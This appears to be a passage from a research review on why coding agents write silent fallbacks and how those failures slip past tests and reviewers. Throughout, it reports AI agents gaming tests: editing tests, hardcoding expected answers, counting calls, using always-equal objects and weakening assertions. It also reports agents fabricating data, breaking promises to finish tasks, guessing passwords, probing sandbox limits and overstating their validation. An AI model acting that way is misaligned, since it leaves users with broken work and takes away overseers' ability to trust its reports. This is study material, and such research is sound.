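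A grader that reads the code can cancel the fallback's advantage. If a reviewer rejects a share *q* of fallbacks and accepts every version that raises, the fallback's chance of passing becomes 0.90(1 − *q*). This drops below 0.82 once *q* passes about 9%, so catching one silent fallback in ten would be enough. But graders can also increase the fallback's advantage, and one that used Uddin's rubric would score the longer *get_price* higher.

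The calculation describes an incentive and does not establish that training acts on it.

### How a fallback differs from a hardcoded answer

The clearest form of test gaming is a hardcoded answer, such as the function that returns 12.50 for product A17. Both that function and the longer *get_price* satisfy a visible check without ensuring that customers see real prices, which was the purpose of the check. The resemblance is closest if the error handler returns 12.50 instead of 0, because the fallback is then itself a hardcoded answer and passes even the strict test during an outage.

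Asking for A18 exposes the hardcoded function even when nothing has failed, but a test exposes the fallback only if it makes the supplier fail.

Silent fallbacks and hard-coded test answers also leave different evidence of why someone wrote them. A function that contains both a test's input and its expected answer almost certainly came from someone who had seen the test. A handler that returns 0 contains no trace of a test, and programmers write such handlers even in projects without tests. The author may believe that a shop should stay open during an outage and may not have thought about what a price of 0 does at the checkout. Keeping the page working despite a failure is what the shop wants for a recommendations panel, but it is hard to imagine a shop that wants a price function to recognise its own tests.

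An agent may write code to pass a test it can't see. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that the model sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, instead of by what the task requested. The September card for the 5.1 models measures a milder habit, reasoning about a grader that the prompt never mentioned. Anthropic found this in most of the long coding episodes at the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, and the rate changed little during training. It doesn't think most of these episodes involved exploiting the grader, and thinking about how someone will check the work is often just diligence. Still, the absence of a visible test doesn't prove that an agent wrote a fallback to serve the task rather than to pass a check.

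"Gaming" is a poor label for a fallback found in finished code, because the same line can come from caution, habit or an attempt to get past a check, and the code rarely shows which.

### Tests that contradict the task

Impossible tasks like those in *EPISTEME* remove some of this uncertainty. The original set comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) and, in its final form, has impossible versions of 103 hard programming-contest problems and 349 repair tasks from real software projects. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version changes a single expected result. For example, one contest problem asks how many integers in a range meet certain conditions, and the altered test expects 3 when the right answer is 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy that contradicts it.

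The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions told them to follow the written description, leave the tests alone and stop to explain any flaw they found, so a pass counts as cheating. For the repair tasks, Zhong and colleagues also ran the original correct fix and an empty fix against the altered tests, and discarded any task that either fix passed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting repair tasks, but on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy repair tasks than of hard ones, perhaps because even cheating in a large project requires some understanding of it.

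The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests despite the instruction, which accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting repair tasks. Others recognised a particular test and returned its expected answer, as the A17 function does. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once made a function count its own calls so it could give a different answer the second time. GPT-5 wrote a type of value that counted as equal to any text, so one result could match two contradictory expectations.

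None of these is a silent fallback, and an agent has little reason to write one on this benchmark. If a test wrongly expects 3, code that returns 0 fails, and so does code that raises an error. In the notation above, *w* and *x* are both close to 0, so the fallback gains almost nothing. The cheating rate measures how often a model puts passing a test ahead of following its written instructions. A model inclined to do that could also write fallbacks, but one that never cheated on these tasks might still wrap every network call in a handler that returns 0.

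When the agents couldn't see the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, since it is hard to match an expected result without knowing it. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from agents that had broadened their solutions to handle unexpected tests, which is closer to defensive coding than to the tricks above. A catch-all handler doesn't require knowledge of the tests either, so hiding them would probably do much less to prevent silent fallbacks than to prevent cheating.

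Gaming a test can look like ordinary caution. In one case, the task was to make Django, a web framework, use the current names of two database settings instead of the outdated ones. The test had been altered to expect the outdated setting to take priority when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and described it as backward compatibility, meaning support for users who still had the old names. A second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task. Silent fallbacks can be explained just as respectably, for example as a way to keep a page up.

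That checking method caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on repair tasks. By the earlier arithmetic, even 42% would be more than enough to make a fallback a losing choice, if reviewers recognised fallbacks as often as these models recognised cheating and seldom rejected honest code. The Django case is a reason to doubt that reviewers would recognise fallbacks that often.

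### Instructions, repeated attempts and a way out

Small changes in the setting moved GPT-5's cheating rate a long way. All the figures below are for the conflicting versions of the tasks.

| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Repair tasks | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Repair tasks | 54% | 9% |

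The looser instructions still told the model not to modify the tests. The strictest ones also told it to stop if a test contradicted the description and not to shape the code around the test. Instructions had a much smaller effect on the repair tasks, which are closer to the work programmers give agents.

Letting the agents submit repeatedly, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate across the models from 80% to 83% on the ordinary repair tasks, but it also raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the conflicting ones. Repeated attempts gave the agents more chances to correct honest mistakes, and also more chances to find a dishonest solution when no honest one existed.

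The option to stop worked well for OpenAI's models, reducing o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Dip and colleagues saw something similar when they allowed agents to answer "cannot be determined" about a suspect count. Both results suggest that agents often produce a false success because the task offers no acceptable way to report failure. A function that must return a number has the same problem unless its author lets it raise an exception.

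### What recent system cards measure

ImpossibleBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since published results for newer ones. For its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated an evaluation on impossible coding tasks, with tools like those in Claude Code. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the results, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of the tasks by default and 20.0% when its instructions discouraged cheating. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These tasks differ from Zhong and colleagues', so the figures don't measure how much models have improved since GPT-5.

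Another evaluation in the card is closer to the use of placeholder data. Anthropic edited computer environments to make the requested steps impossible, for instance by asking the model to forward an email that didn't exist. The model was supposed to tell the user rather than write a new email and forward that, much as a shop's agent might invent a price the supplier never sent. Mythos Preview did something of this kind in 13.3% of cases with neutral instructions and 3.8% with instructions against it, less often than Opus 4.6.

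During training, Anthropic also saw Mythos Preview enter placeholder data into what appeared to be production systems and fabricate missing input as though someone had supplied it. The June card again lists fabricated inputs. Of the observations in the cards, these most resemble the failures in this field. They show that the behaviour occurs in strong recent models, but neither card gives a frequency, so we can't tell from them how often users would encounter it.

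The September card for Mythos 5.1 covers a situation that agents often face in real projects, a login screen with no password provided. All the Claude models tested tried to guess the login details in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried to break through the environment's restrictions. Like a silent fallback, guessing a password avoids telling the user that the task can't go ahead as described, although the agent is still trying to reach the real data. Anthropic lists impossible tasks as a possible blind spot of its broader behavioural audit and says that many more such scenarios deserve testing.

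The same card reports how often a model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of training environments, the rate was 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. These low rates are good news about false reports but provide little evidence about fallbacks. The classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions, so it would probably not flag an agent that adds `except Exception: return 0` and tells the user that the function "now handles supplier errors". The false information appears later, when the program is running and the checkout shows a price of 0.

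OpenAI's figure is more striking but less relevant to silent fallbacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. An agent that returns 0 for every price could still pass this evaluation, because it can do that without going beyond its permitted target.

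## What in training and use could produce the habit

Under a test-based reward, code that returns a default earns *e*(*w* − *x*) more reward than code that raises an error, so a model trained on lenient tests could learn to write silent fallbacks. The habit could also come from ratings by people who dislike crashes, training on the suggestions users accept, imitation of public code, or an instruction to finish the job. More than one of these causes may apply, and the remedy depends on the cause. Any user can change an instruction, but only the model's developer can fix its training tests.

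### Five explanations

If some training tests run *get_price* against an unreliable supplier and accept any number, attempts with a catch-all handler that returns a number will pass more often, and reinforcement learning will lead the model to write more such handlers. This doesn't depend on the model having any information about the tests. The habit could then spread to code that nobody tests, because training a model on one set of tasks also affects its behaviour on others. The weak point of this explanation is the assumption that the supplier sometimes fails during tests. If the tests used a mock supplier that always responds, the handler wouldn't raise the pass rate, so reinforcement learning wouldn't favour it.

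Parris puts more weight on human ratings. Under Parris's Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis, people judge a crash very harshly and a wrong or degraded result much less so, and training then pushes a model towards code that looks correct in the conditions its raters are likely to try. For example, a rater who runs both versions of *get_price* without a valid key gets a traceback from one and a 0 from the other. Parris includes runs in a simple sandbox among those conditions, so the hypothesis overlaps with test-based reward, but a rater can also read the code. An experienced programmer may mark down `except Exception: return 0`, while a beginner may take it for thoroughness.

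Jamie Twiss, who found GPT-5 replacing a missing column with row numbers, suspects that the habit comes from training on whether users accept code. If a user keeps a suggestion, the model's developer can treat that as a sign that it was good. Users reject a program that crashes on its first run, but they may accept one that displays a plausible invented price.

A model can learn the habit by imitation, without being rewarded for it. Parris's scanner found exception-handling faults in human-written files too, and a model that learns to predict such code will learn to reproduce its faults. Imitation of human code alone doesn't explain why the fault rate was higher in files from coding agents. But newer models also learn from code that earlier models wrote, as the fine-tuning data for *Rufus-Air* shows, and a habit could grow stronger each time one model copies another.

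The last explanation is how people use a finished model. OpenAI's *Model guidance*, which includes the company's guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, provides a full set of standing instructions for a coding agent. They tell the model to "deliver working code, not just a plan", to make reasonable assumptions and complete a working version if details are missing, and not to end its turn with questions unless it is truly blocked. An agent without a key for the supplier's service could treat the key as a missing detail and assume a price, or treat it as a blocker and ask.

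The same instructions forbid broad handlers and silent defaults, and they let the agent finish with "an explicit blocker plus a targeted question". OpenAI therefore didn't intend the lines about working code as permission to invent a price. But it refined the prompt against internal evaluations that covered correctness, completeness and "bias for action", so wording that made the model stop more often could have scored worse. OpenAI also advises people running evaluations to increase the model's autonomy, but notes that more clarification may be desirable in actual use.

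### What each explanation predicts

The table lists predictions about the rate of silent fallbacks, inferred from each mechanism. Parris proposes only the comparison in the first column of predictions.

| Explanation | From base model to finished model | Tasks with and without tests | Older and newer models | Permission to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-based reward | Rises during reinforcement learning | Depends on whether training tests accept defaults or demand errors | Rises with more of this training, unless the tests improve | Helps little if the habit is ingrained |
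| Human ratings | Rises with training on ratings | Little difference | Depends on the raters' skill | Helps if raters also accepted honest refusals |
| Users' acceptance | Rises with training on product data | Little difference | Rises as developers use more of this data | Helps little |
| Imitation | Already present in the base model | Little difference | Level, or rising as AI-written code spreads | Helps little |
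| Instructions | Changes with the prompt | Highest where something missing blocks the task | Rises if newer models obey more literally | Helps a lot |

Several cells in the table are uncertain. A model that learned to write fallbacks from tests might write them everywhere, or mainly in projects that contain tests. Training can also teach a model to respond to permission to stop, in which case the last column can't show whether the habit comes from training or from instructions.

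Developers have confirmed that they train models on tests, ratings and users' responses. The claim that any of this training makes models write more silent fallbacks is an inference from outside the laboratories. Twiss had no access to the training of the models in the missing-column test, and Parris worked from finished code.

### Base models and finished models

Parris lists a controlled comparison of base models with models trained on human feedback as a next step, and hopes it will turn observational evidence into direct experimental proof. The comparison would prove less than that, because if the models trained on human feedback wrote more fallbacks, any training stage after pre-training could be responsible. Finding equal rates would be more informative, since imitation of pre-training data would then be the leading explanation.

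*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of two families of open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. The tuned versions followed instructions better but were often worse at filling a gap in an unfinished program. In one example, a tuned model added unrequested conditional branches, and the program failed. The researchers describe unnecessary surrounding code as a common tendency of such models.

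That resembles Karpathy's complaint about over-defensive code, but an extra branch is not a swallowed exception, and this one caused a visible error. The study also used supervised fine-tuning, so even a clear rise in exception handlers at this stage would suggest that the habit came from the sample answers, not from tests or raters. The method is more useful here than the result, because the researchers tuned a Qwen model themselves and tested copies saved during tuning. Counting silent fallbacks in such copies after every stage of training could show where the habit begins.

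Researchers could test the reward explanation more directly by training two copies of an open model on the same tasks, changing only the tests that simulate an outage. The first copy's code would pass those tests if it returned any number, while the second's would have to raise an exception. If the first copy then wrote more fallbacks in unrelated code, the difference in tests would have to be the cause.

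### How rewards score a crash

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of an all-or-nothing reward with a three-second time limit. A crash and a wrong price both score 0, so a fallback raises the score only if a test accepts the default value it returns.

Some researchers give partial credit instead. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a small model on programming-contest problems, where most attempts fail every test and an all-or-nothing reward therefore teaches the model almost nothing. Their score for working code rises in stages:

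| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | 0.0 |
| Valid syntax, but the program crashes | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error but prints nothing | 0.4 |
| Prints something, but passes no test | 0.6 |
| Passes *k* of *T* tests | 0.6 + 0.4*k*/*T* |

Catching a crash and printing 0 raises a program's score from 0.2 to 0.6, even if only the right answer passes each test. In the earlier notation, *w* and *x* are both 0, so the whole gain of 0.4 comes from the partial credit. The score makes up 60% of the total reward, and a security scan makes up the rest, so the total rises by 0.24. A one-line program that prints 0 would do just as well. A correct program scores 1.0, so the incentive is strongest for a model that can't solve the problem.

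Sijwali and Saha did not count exception handlers, and their pilot was too small to show much. It used 20 problems per model, and the best model passed any tests on only one of them. In their earlier benchmark of three open models, only about 5% of failures were crashes, while 60% were wrong output and 25% were no output, so there were few crashes for exception handlers to hide. Contest programs read input and print an answer, whereas production code also contacts services that go down. Outsiders can't tell whether any large developer gives partial credit in training for not crashing.

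There is better evidence that test-based training encourages other shortcuts. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on a training system for coding agents, reports that before the system's developers added defences, agents looked up the answer in a project's saved history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4%. Silent fallbacks are not among the six faults it lists. Their absence is only weak evidence against the idea that rewards encourage them, because the list covers rewards that no longer matched performance on the task, and a fallback that passes the ordinary tests would look like a success.

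One of the six faults was in the training system. If a project had not been built completely, the agent could receive a reward of 0 for a failure unrelated to its code. The reward was ambiguous in the same way as a price of 0, because it could reflect either the agent's code or a setup error. The developers made the build fail fast and report the setup error separately.

### What models do when they think a grader prefers fallbacks

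*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their coding style to suit a grader, the automated process that scores their work. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had access to unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3. They tested three style choices: two ways of building a list, single or double quotation marks, and "defensive" or "offensive" error handling. A defensive program caught specific exceptions and returned a fallback, while an offensive one failed fast.

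A model that reads a grader's preference in its prompt may suspect a test and answer accordingly, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs through training. They invented a world in which, for example, graders prefer defensive code and users prefer code that fails fast. For each of the two preferences, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents set in that world, including memos, news articles and style guides. The documents described what graders and users wanted but never how AI models behaved. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks.

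Setting the two preferences against each other removes an ambiguity. A model that learns only that graders like defensive code may infer that users like it too, and write it to please the users. If *R* is the share of programs written defensively, the measure is

logit *R*(grader prefers defensive, users prefer fail-fast) − logit *R*(grader prefers fail-fast, users prefer defensive)

where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps a change near 0% or 100% from looking too small, so a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 90% to 96% both count as about 1. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, against a fictional European law on coding style.

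They applied the method to four versions of o3 without safety training, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. Averaged over the three styles and 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but on a set of agentic programming exercises, which are closer to the work programmers give agents, the estimated probability of any rise was only 60% to 81%, depending on what the grader was in conflict with.

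The o3 trend averages three styles, so we can't tell from it how much error handling contributed, but results for other models are more specific. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's error handling shifted most clearly towards the preferences of the party it had learned to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests until it learned to edit the tests. That version's error handling depended much more on the grader's supposed preference than the original model's did.

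So at least some models change their error handling when they believe a grader prefers another style. This doesn't show that real graders prefer fallbacks, because the researchers invented the preferences, and a grader known to reward failing fast could push a model away from fallbacks. Rewards could also produce the habit without this behaviour. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can earn high rewards without representing a reward. It could learn silent fallbacks from lenient tests and keep writing them regardless of what it believed about graders.

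A smaller finding bears more directly on the origin of the habit, and it counts slightly against test-based reward. Before changing any beliefs, the researchers measured how often each of four versions of o3 used *try* and *except* on the short tasks. The rates were similarly close to an extreme in all four, so the reinforcement learning between versions seems to have had little effect on how often the model used them. But the first version had already had some of that training, and a rate so close to an extreme has little room to move.

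Redwood also trained Kimi K2.5, an open model, until it edited tests. On a coding task that required the agent to make a promise, the original and the test-editing version both wrote almost no `try` blocks, whichever preference they had learned. Training on tests can evidently produce a model that cheats without making it write defensive code everywhere.

### Learning from users' responses

Cursor, which makes one of the coding tools in DAPLab's study, trains on the kind of signal that Twiss suspects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company converts users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in the user's project 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

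Most of this feedback arrives within an hour of the edit. Suppose the supplier's service fails at random about once a month. The chance that it fails in that hour is about 1 in 720, so the feedback would almost never reflect what either version of *get_price* does in an outage, and would neither encourage nor discourage silent fallbacks. But a wrong field name causes a failure on the first run. The short version then shows the user an error message, while a version with a plausible default may show nothing wrong, so users are more likely to accept the fallback.

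Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they are trying to get something done. That holds for faults that users notice in time, but the paper's two examples of gaming were not such faults. Cursor originally discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call, so its model Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

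The second example contradicts Twiss's theory, or at least a simple version of it, because training on users' responses had made the model stop and ask too often rather than invent values. Whether such training encourages fallbacks appears to depend on how the reward scores an agent that does nothing. If the reward doesn't penalise questions, the agent asks them. A developer who then penalises them too heavily could push the agent towards guessing, although Cursor says it still wants questions about ambiguous requests.

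### Older and newer models

Twiss's comparison of GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 fits every explanation except steady imitation of the same human code, which would predict no change between the models. OpenAI could have added test-based training, ratings, users' responses and AI-written examples for GPT-5, and any of these might have made it more inclined to return code that runs. GPT-5 may also have taken the request to return only corrected code more literally. Karpathy's remark about exceptions doesn't help choose between these explanations either, since it describes the models of late 2025 without comparing them with earlier ones.

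A difference between models can also come from the prompt. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports how well models predicted what short Python programs would do. The original prompt asked for the program's output and did not mention exceptions. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 was right about 15% of the time on programs that end in an exception, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano was right about 72% of the time. Adding an instruction about exceptions and an example raised the figures to 81% and 88%, which narrowed the gap from 57 points to seven.

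GPT-5.2 evidently understood exceptions. The researchers suspect that the models focused too narrowly on producing a value. Predicting an exception is a different task from deciding whether to catch one, but a model could focus in a similarly narrow way when a user asks for "a function that returns the price". A newer model might follow the word "returns" more strictly than an older one and supply a number in every case. Twiss's test can't distinguish a change in the model's habits from a change in how it interprets requests.

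### Permission to stop

The instruction explanation has the strongest experimental support, because researchers outside the laboratories can change a prompt and keep everything else the same. When the model had an acceptable way to stop, GPT-5 cheated much less in Zhong and colleagues' tests, and wrong answers fell sharply in Dip and colleagues'. Neither group counted silent fallbacks, but in both experiments the model had to choose between faking success and admitting failure, as an agent without a supplier key does.

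These results show that instructions can control the behaviour, but not that they caused it, since a model could learn during training to finish by any means and still obey when someone explicitly allows it to stop. The same option changed Claude Opus 4.1's behaviour much less, which suggests that training matters too. Permission to stop also doesn't prevent every silent fallback. An agent that finishes *get_price* and wraps it in a handler in case of a future outage has met no obstacle that would give it a reason to stop.

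Højmark and colleagues found a sign that the tendency to finish tasks can come from training. In one task, an agent needed special rights to use an editing tool, and its supervisor would grant them only if the agent promised never to use the tool. The agent could not both keep its promise and complete the work. The researchers again trained copies of the model on invented documents, this time ones in which finishing a task conflicted with being honest about failure.

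| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before reading any of the documents. A prompt that asks for working code may therefore reinforce a tendency the model already has. But the tendency wasn't fixed, as the 9% shows, and the late version gave it up more readily than the early one once it believed that graders reward honesty.

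## How hidden failures pass tests and review

Code that contains `except Exception: return 0` goes through several checks. The agent runs tests, a tool measures how much of the code they cover, a person or another model reviews the change, and a monitoring service watches the live shop for errors. The longer version of *get_price* can pass all of these checks.

### The agent's own tests

An agent usually writes the function and its test in the same session. The test might look like this:

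```python
def test_price():
    supplier.fetch = Mock(return_value={"price": 12.50})
    assert get_price("A17") == 12.50
```

This mock always returns a response, so the handler never runs. The test also can't catch a wrong assumption about the supplier. If the real field is "unit_price" but the agent used "price" in both the function and the mock, the test still passes.

Agents tend to stop once their own tests pass. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program over several stages, passing their own tests was a weak sign of success. The agents' work passed 52.9% of hidden tests when their own final tests had passed, and 47.9% when those tests had failed. Agents also had more trouble finding their mistakes than fixing them. They left earlier errors unnoticed in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, but repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where they noticed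 one.

Task descriptions also seldom mention problems like a supplier's outage. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected pairs of changes in which the second fixed a defect that the first had introduced. They gave eleven models the task behind each first change and checked whether the models could complete it without the defect. The models succeeded in 6% to 25% of cases, although the failures include cases where the model didn't complete the task.

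Some tests would pass even if the function they test did nothing. *SWE Atlas* (2026) checks agents' tests by breaking the code and seeing whether the tests fail. In one task, it replaced the body of an email-processing function with `return 0`. GPT-5.4's tests still passed because they used a mailbox of messages the program had already seen, for which 0 was the right answer. A test with unread messages would have failed.

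An agent that tests only a working supplier is following common practice, since people also neglect to test how their code handles failures. *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) cites an earlier study of Java projects in which only 13% of tests could trigger an exception. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared 20 test files from agents with 20 from people and found the agents' assertions somewhat weaker.

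### How often agents use mocks

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects with configuration files for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Agents also changed tests more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% of other commits.

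The gap is smaller when agents and people are compared within the same projects. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else. In the 282 projects with fewer agent commits, the shares were 27% and 24%, a difference Hora and Robbes call negligible. So part of the overall gap probably comes from the kinds of project that use agents most.

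A mock is often the easiest way to simulate an outage, since a programmer can set it to raise an error. Hora and Robbes found that agents use mocks a little more than people do. They detected mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in names in the code, so their figures don't separate mocks that always respond from mocks that fail, and don't show that agents' tests miss more outages.

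### Mocks that behave unlike the real service

*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what mocks do in tests. Its opening example is a test of a payment function. The test uses a mock bank that times out on the first call and accepts the payment on the second, then checks that the function called the bank exactly twice. A faulty version of the function that makes a third call also reports a successful payment, but it fails the check on the number of calls.

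One benchmark consists of 165 sets of tests from Java and Python projects, with the parts that set up and check the mocks removed. Models had to restore those parts. Six models attempted this on their own, as did three coding agents that all ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro. The agents could run the tests and revise their work, which made the tests much more likely to pass. In Java, DeepSeek alone produced passing tests 44% of the time, and the agents did so 71% to 89% of the time.

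Passing more often did not make the mocks more accurate. On the Python tasks, DeepSeek on its own had an F₁ score of 64% for matching the reference mocks' replies, while the agents averaged 49%. In Java, the agents' mock replies were slightly closer to the reference than the six models' average.

In one Java task, Claude Code weakened a test while repairing it. The reference test required exactly two calls to a function. Claude Code first wrote a check for one call, and the test failed. It then changed the check to "at least once", which passed but could no longer detect a third call. In another task, from a trading library, the reference mock returned a series of realistic numbers with some values missing. The agent's mock returned a series of ones, so its test did not cover missing values.

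Ning and colleagues also seeded the code with faults that the reference tests could detect through their mocks. The agents' passing tests caught 60% to 71% of these faults in Java and 70% to 90% in Python. GPT-5.5 working alone caught 91% in Java and 96% in Python, but the agents ran on a different model.

The benchmark supplied the rest of each test, including the situation to be tested, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would think of simulating an outage. But the researchers removed the code of the real components, so the agents had to work out how those components behaved. In the shop example, an agent likewise has to guess how a supplier's service responds when it fails.

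### Full coverage of the wrong behaviour

Many teams require a minimum level of test coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. A single test with a working supplier covers every line of the short *get_price*. In the longer version, the same test misses the handler. An agent that needs to raise the figure can add this:

```python
def test_outage():
    supplier.fetch = Mock(side_effect=TimeoutError)
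    assert get_price("A17") == 0
```

The mock now raises an error, the handler returns 0, and coverage reaches 100%. The coverage tool records that the line ran but doesn't check whether 0 is an acceptable price.

This test may do more harm than having no outage test. It makes the price of 0 part of the function's expected behaviour, so the test will fail if a programmer later removes the handler, and continuous integration will report the correction as a fault. It also looks like the test a careful reviewer would request. A good outage test has almost the same code, but it passes only if the function raises an exception.

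Agents sometimes write tests that let incorrect code pass. According to *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), 75 runs (11.1%) ended with tests with unsound expectations. In some, the agent recognised that a behaviour was wrong but kept a test that required it. In others, it weakened the assertions until they no longer checked the intended property.

### What a reviewer sees

The reviewer then gets a pull request containing a short function with a *try* block, perhaps a log line, and two passing tests, one of them for an outage. The description may say that the function "handles supplier errors gracefully". All of this looks like careful work. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know that the checkout adds the returned price to the order total, but the checkout code isn't part of the change.

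Many pull requests from agents receive little discussion. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted requests, or 22%. Reviewers may have read the others carefully and found nothing to object to.

Relying on an agent's account of its own checks adds risk for reviewers, but the evidence on how much is mixed. In *AgentLens* (2026), 13 of 32 reviews of agents' sessions found overstated or unverifiable claims about validation, such as reporting success after a check had failed. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave fourteen combinations of model and tool small tasks with a tempting shortcut. Most combinations had no runs out of 12 in which they took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and two had two such runs. Both samples are small. Even an honest summary might not help reviewers catch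 the fallback in *get_price*, since "returns 0 if the supplier is unavailable" is true and may sound reasonable.

### Automated reviewers

A team can also ask a second model to review the code. *MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) tested how well this works for trading programs. Models wrote each program from an instruction in traders' slang, and the researchers ran it beside a reference program on the same Bitcoin price data. They counted a silent failure if the program ran but took a different position from the reference in more than 10% of the time steps when either was trading. In one typical fault, the program reset its stop, the price at which it sells to limit a loss, from the latest price at every step instead of setting it from the purchase price.

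These pose a similar problem for a reviewer, although they are not swallowed exceptions. The code runs and has the requested structure, but it does not behave as requested.

Wang and colleagues then gave the instructions and programs to a judge from another benchmark, which used Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning switched off. The judge passed all 55 silent failures by Claude Opus 5.5 and all 120 by GPT-5.4-mini that it examined. It also passed all 188 programs that followed their instructions closely enough to count as faithful, so its approval didn't help identify the faithful ones. Of Opus 5.5's 200 programs, 72.5% were faithful, the same share as among those the judge approved.

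The judge rejected all seven programs that implemented a different strategy altogether. A judge of this kind would probably approve *get_price*, because the function does request a price from the supplier and return it. Sonnet 4 is an old model, and a current one with time to reason might do better, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

Parris ran a smaller trial on code that hides failures. The AIRA scanner and a language model, minimax-m2, each audited three files from a business system against the same checks.

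| File | Checks failed by the scanner | Of these, passed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| deliberation.py | 7 | 7 |
| startup.py | 8 | 8 |
| critic_infrastructure.py | 7 | 2 |

In two of the three files, the model gave a pass to every check that the scanner had marked as failed. The checks it passed most consistently included those for exception suppression and scattered fallbacks.

Parris's headline figure, that the scanner reported 44 findings for every one the model reported, is less reliable. The published counts add up to 3,858 findings by the scanner and 17 by the model, or about 227 to 1. Most of the scanner's findings come from a scan of a whole project, for which the model received only part of the code. Without that scan, the ratio is 33 to 1. Only the row for a group of 28 files gives 44 to 1. The counts may not be comparable in any case, because the scanner counts every occurrence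 of a pattern, while Parris asked the model for a verdict on each check.

Parris concludes that the tendency to hide failures extends from writing code to evaluating it. The trial can't establish that, because a model that is simply poor at finding faults would give the same results. The trial also used only one model.

### Whether newer reviewers do better

The leading models got steadily better at finding bugs in general over six months of 2026. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on 1,800 pull requests with human-confirmed bugs. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they had found afterwards. An agent got credit only if the bug appeared among its top five comments.

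A reviewer that catches most known bugs is useful, and it suggests that the complete failure of the judge in *MintEval* is a poor guide to current tools. But hidden failures are likely to be among the harder cases, because the agents did worse on bugs that human reviewers had missed and struggled with behaviour that depends on the rest of the project, such as the effect of a 0 on the checkout. The benchmark also contains only bugs that somebody found, so it can't include a fallback that nobody has noticed.

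Adding more AI reviewers may help less than their number suggests. *PROBE* (2026) had ten leading models search 20 projects for bugs and compared their reports with 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed. The models agreed with one another more than with the maintainers. Some of the reports that matched no fix may be real bugs that nobody has fixed yet, so the disagreement with maintainers isn't all model error. But if the models tend to notice the same things, a second reviewer is more likely to miss a fallback that the first one missed.

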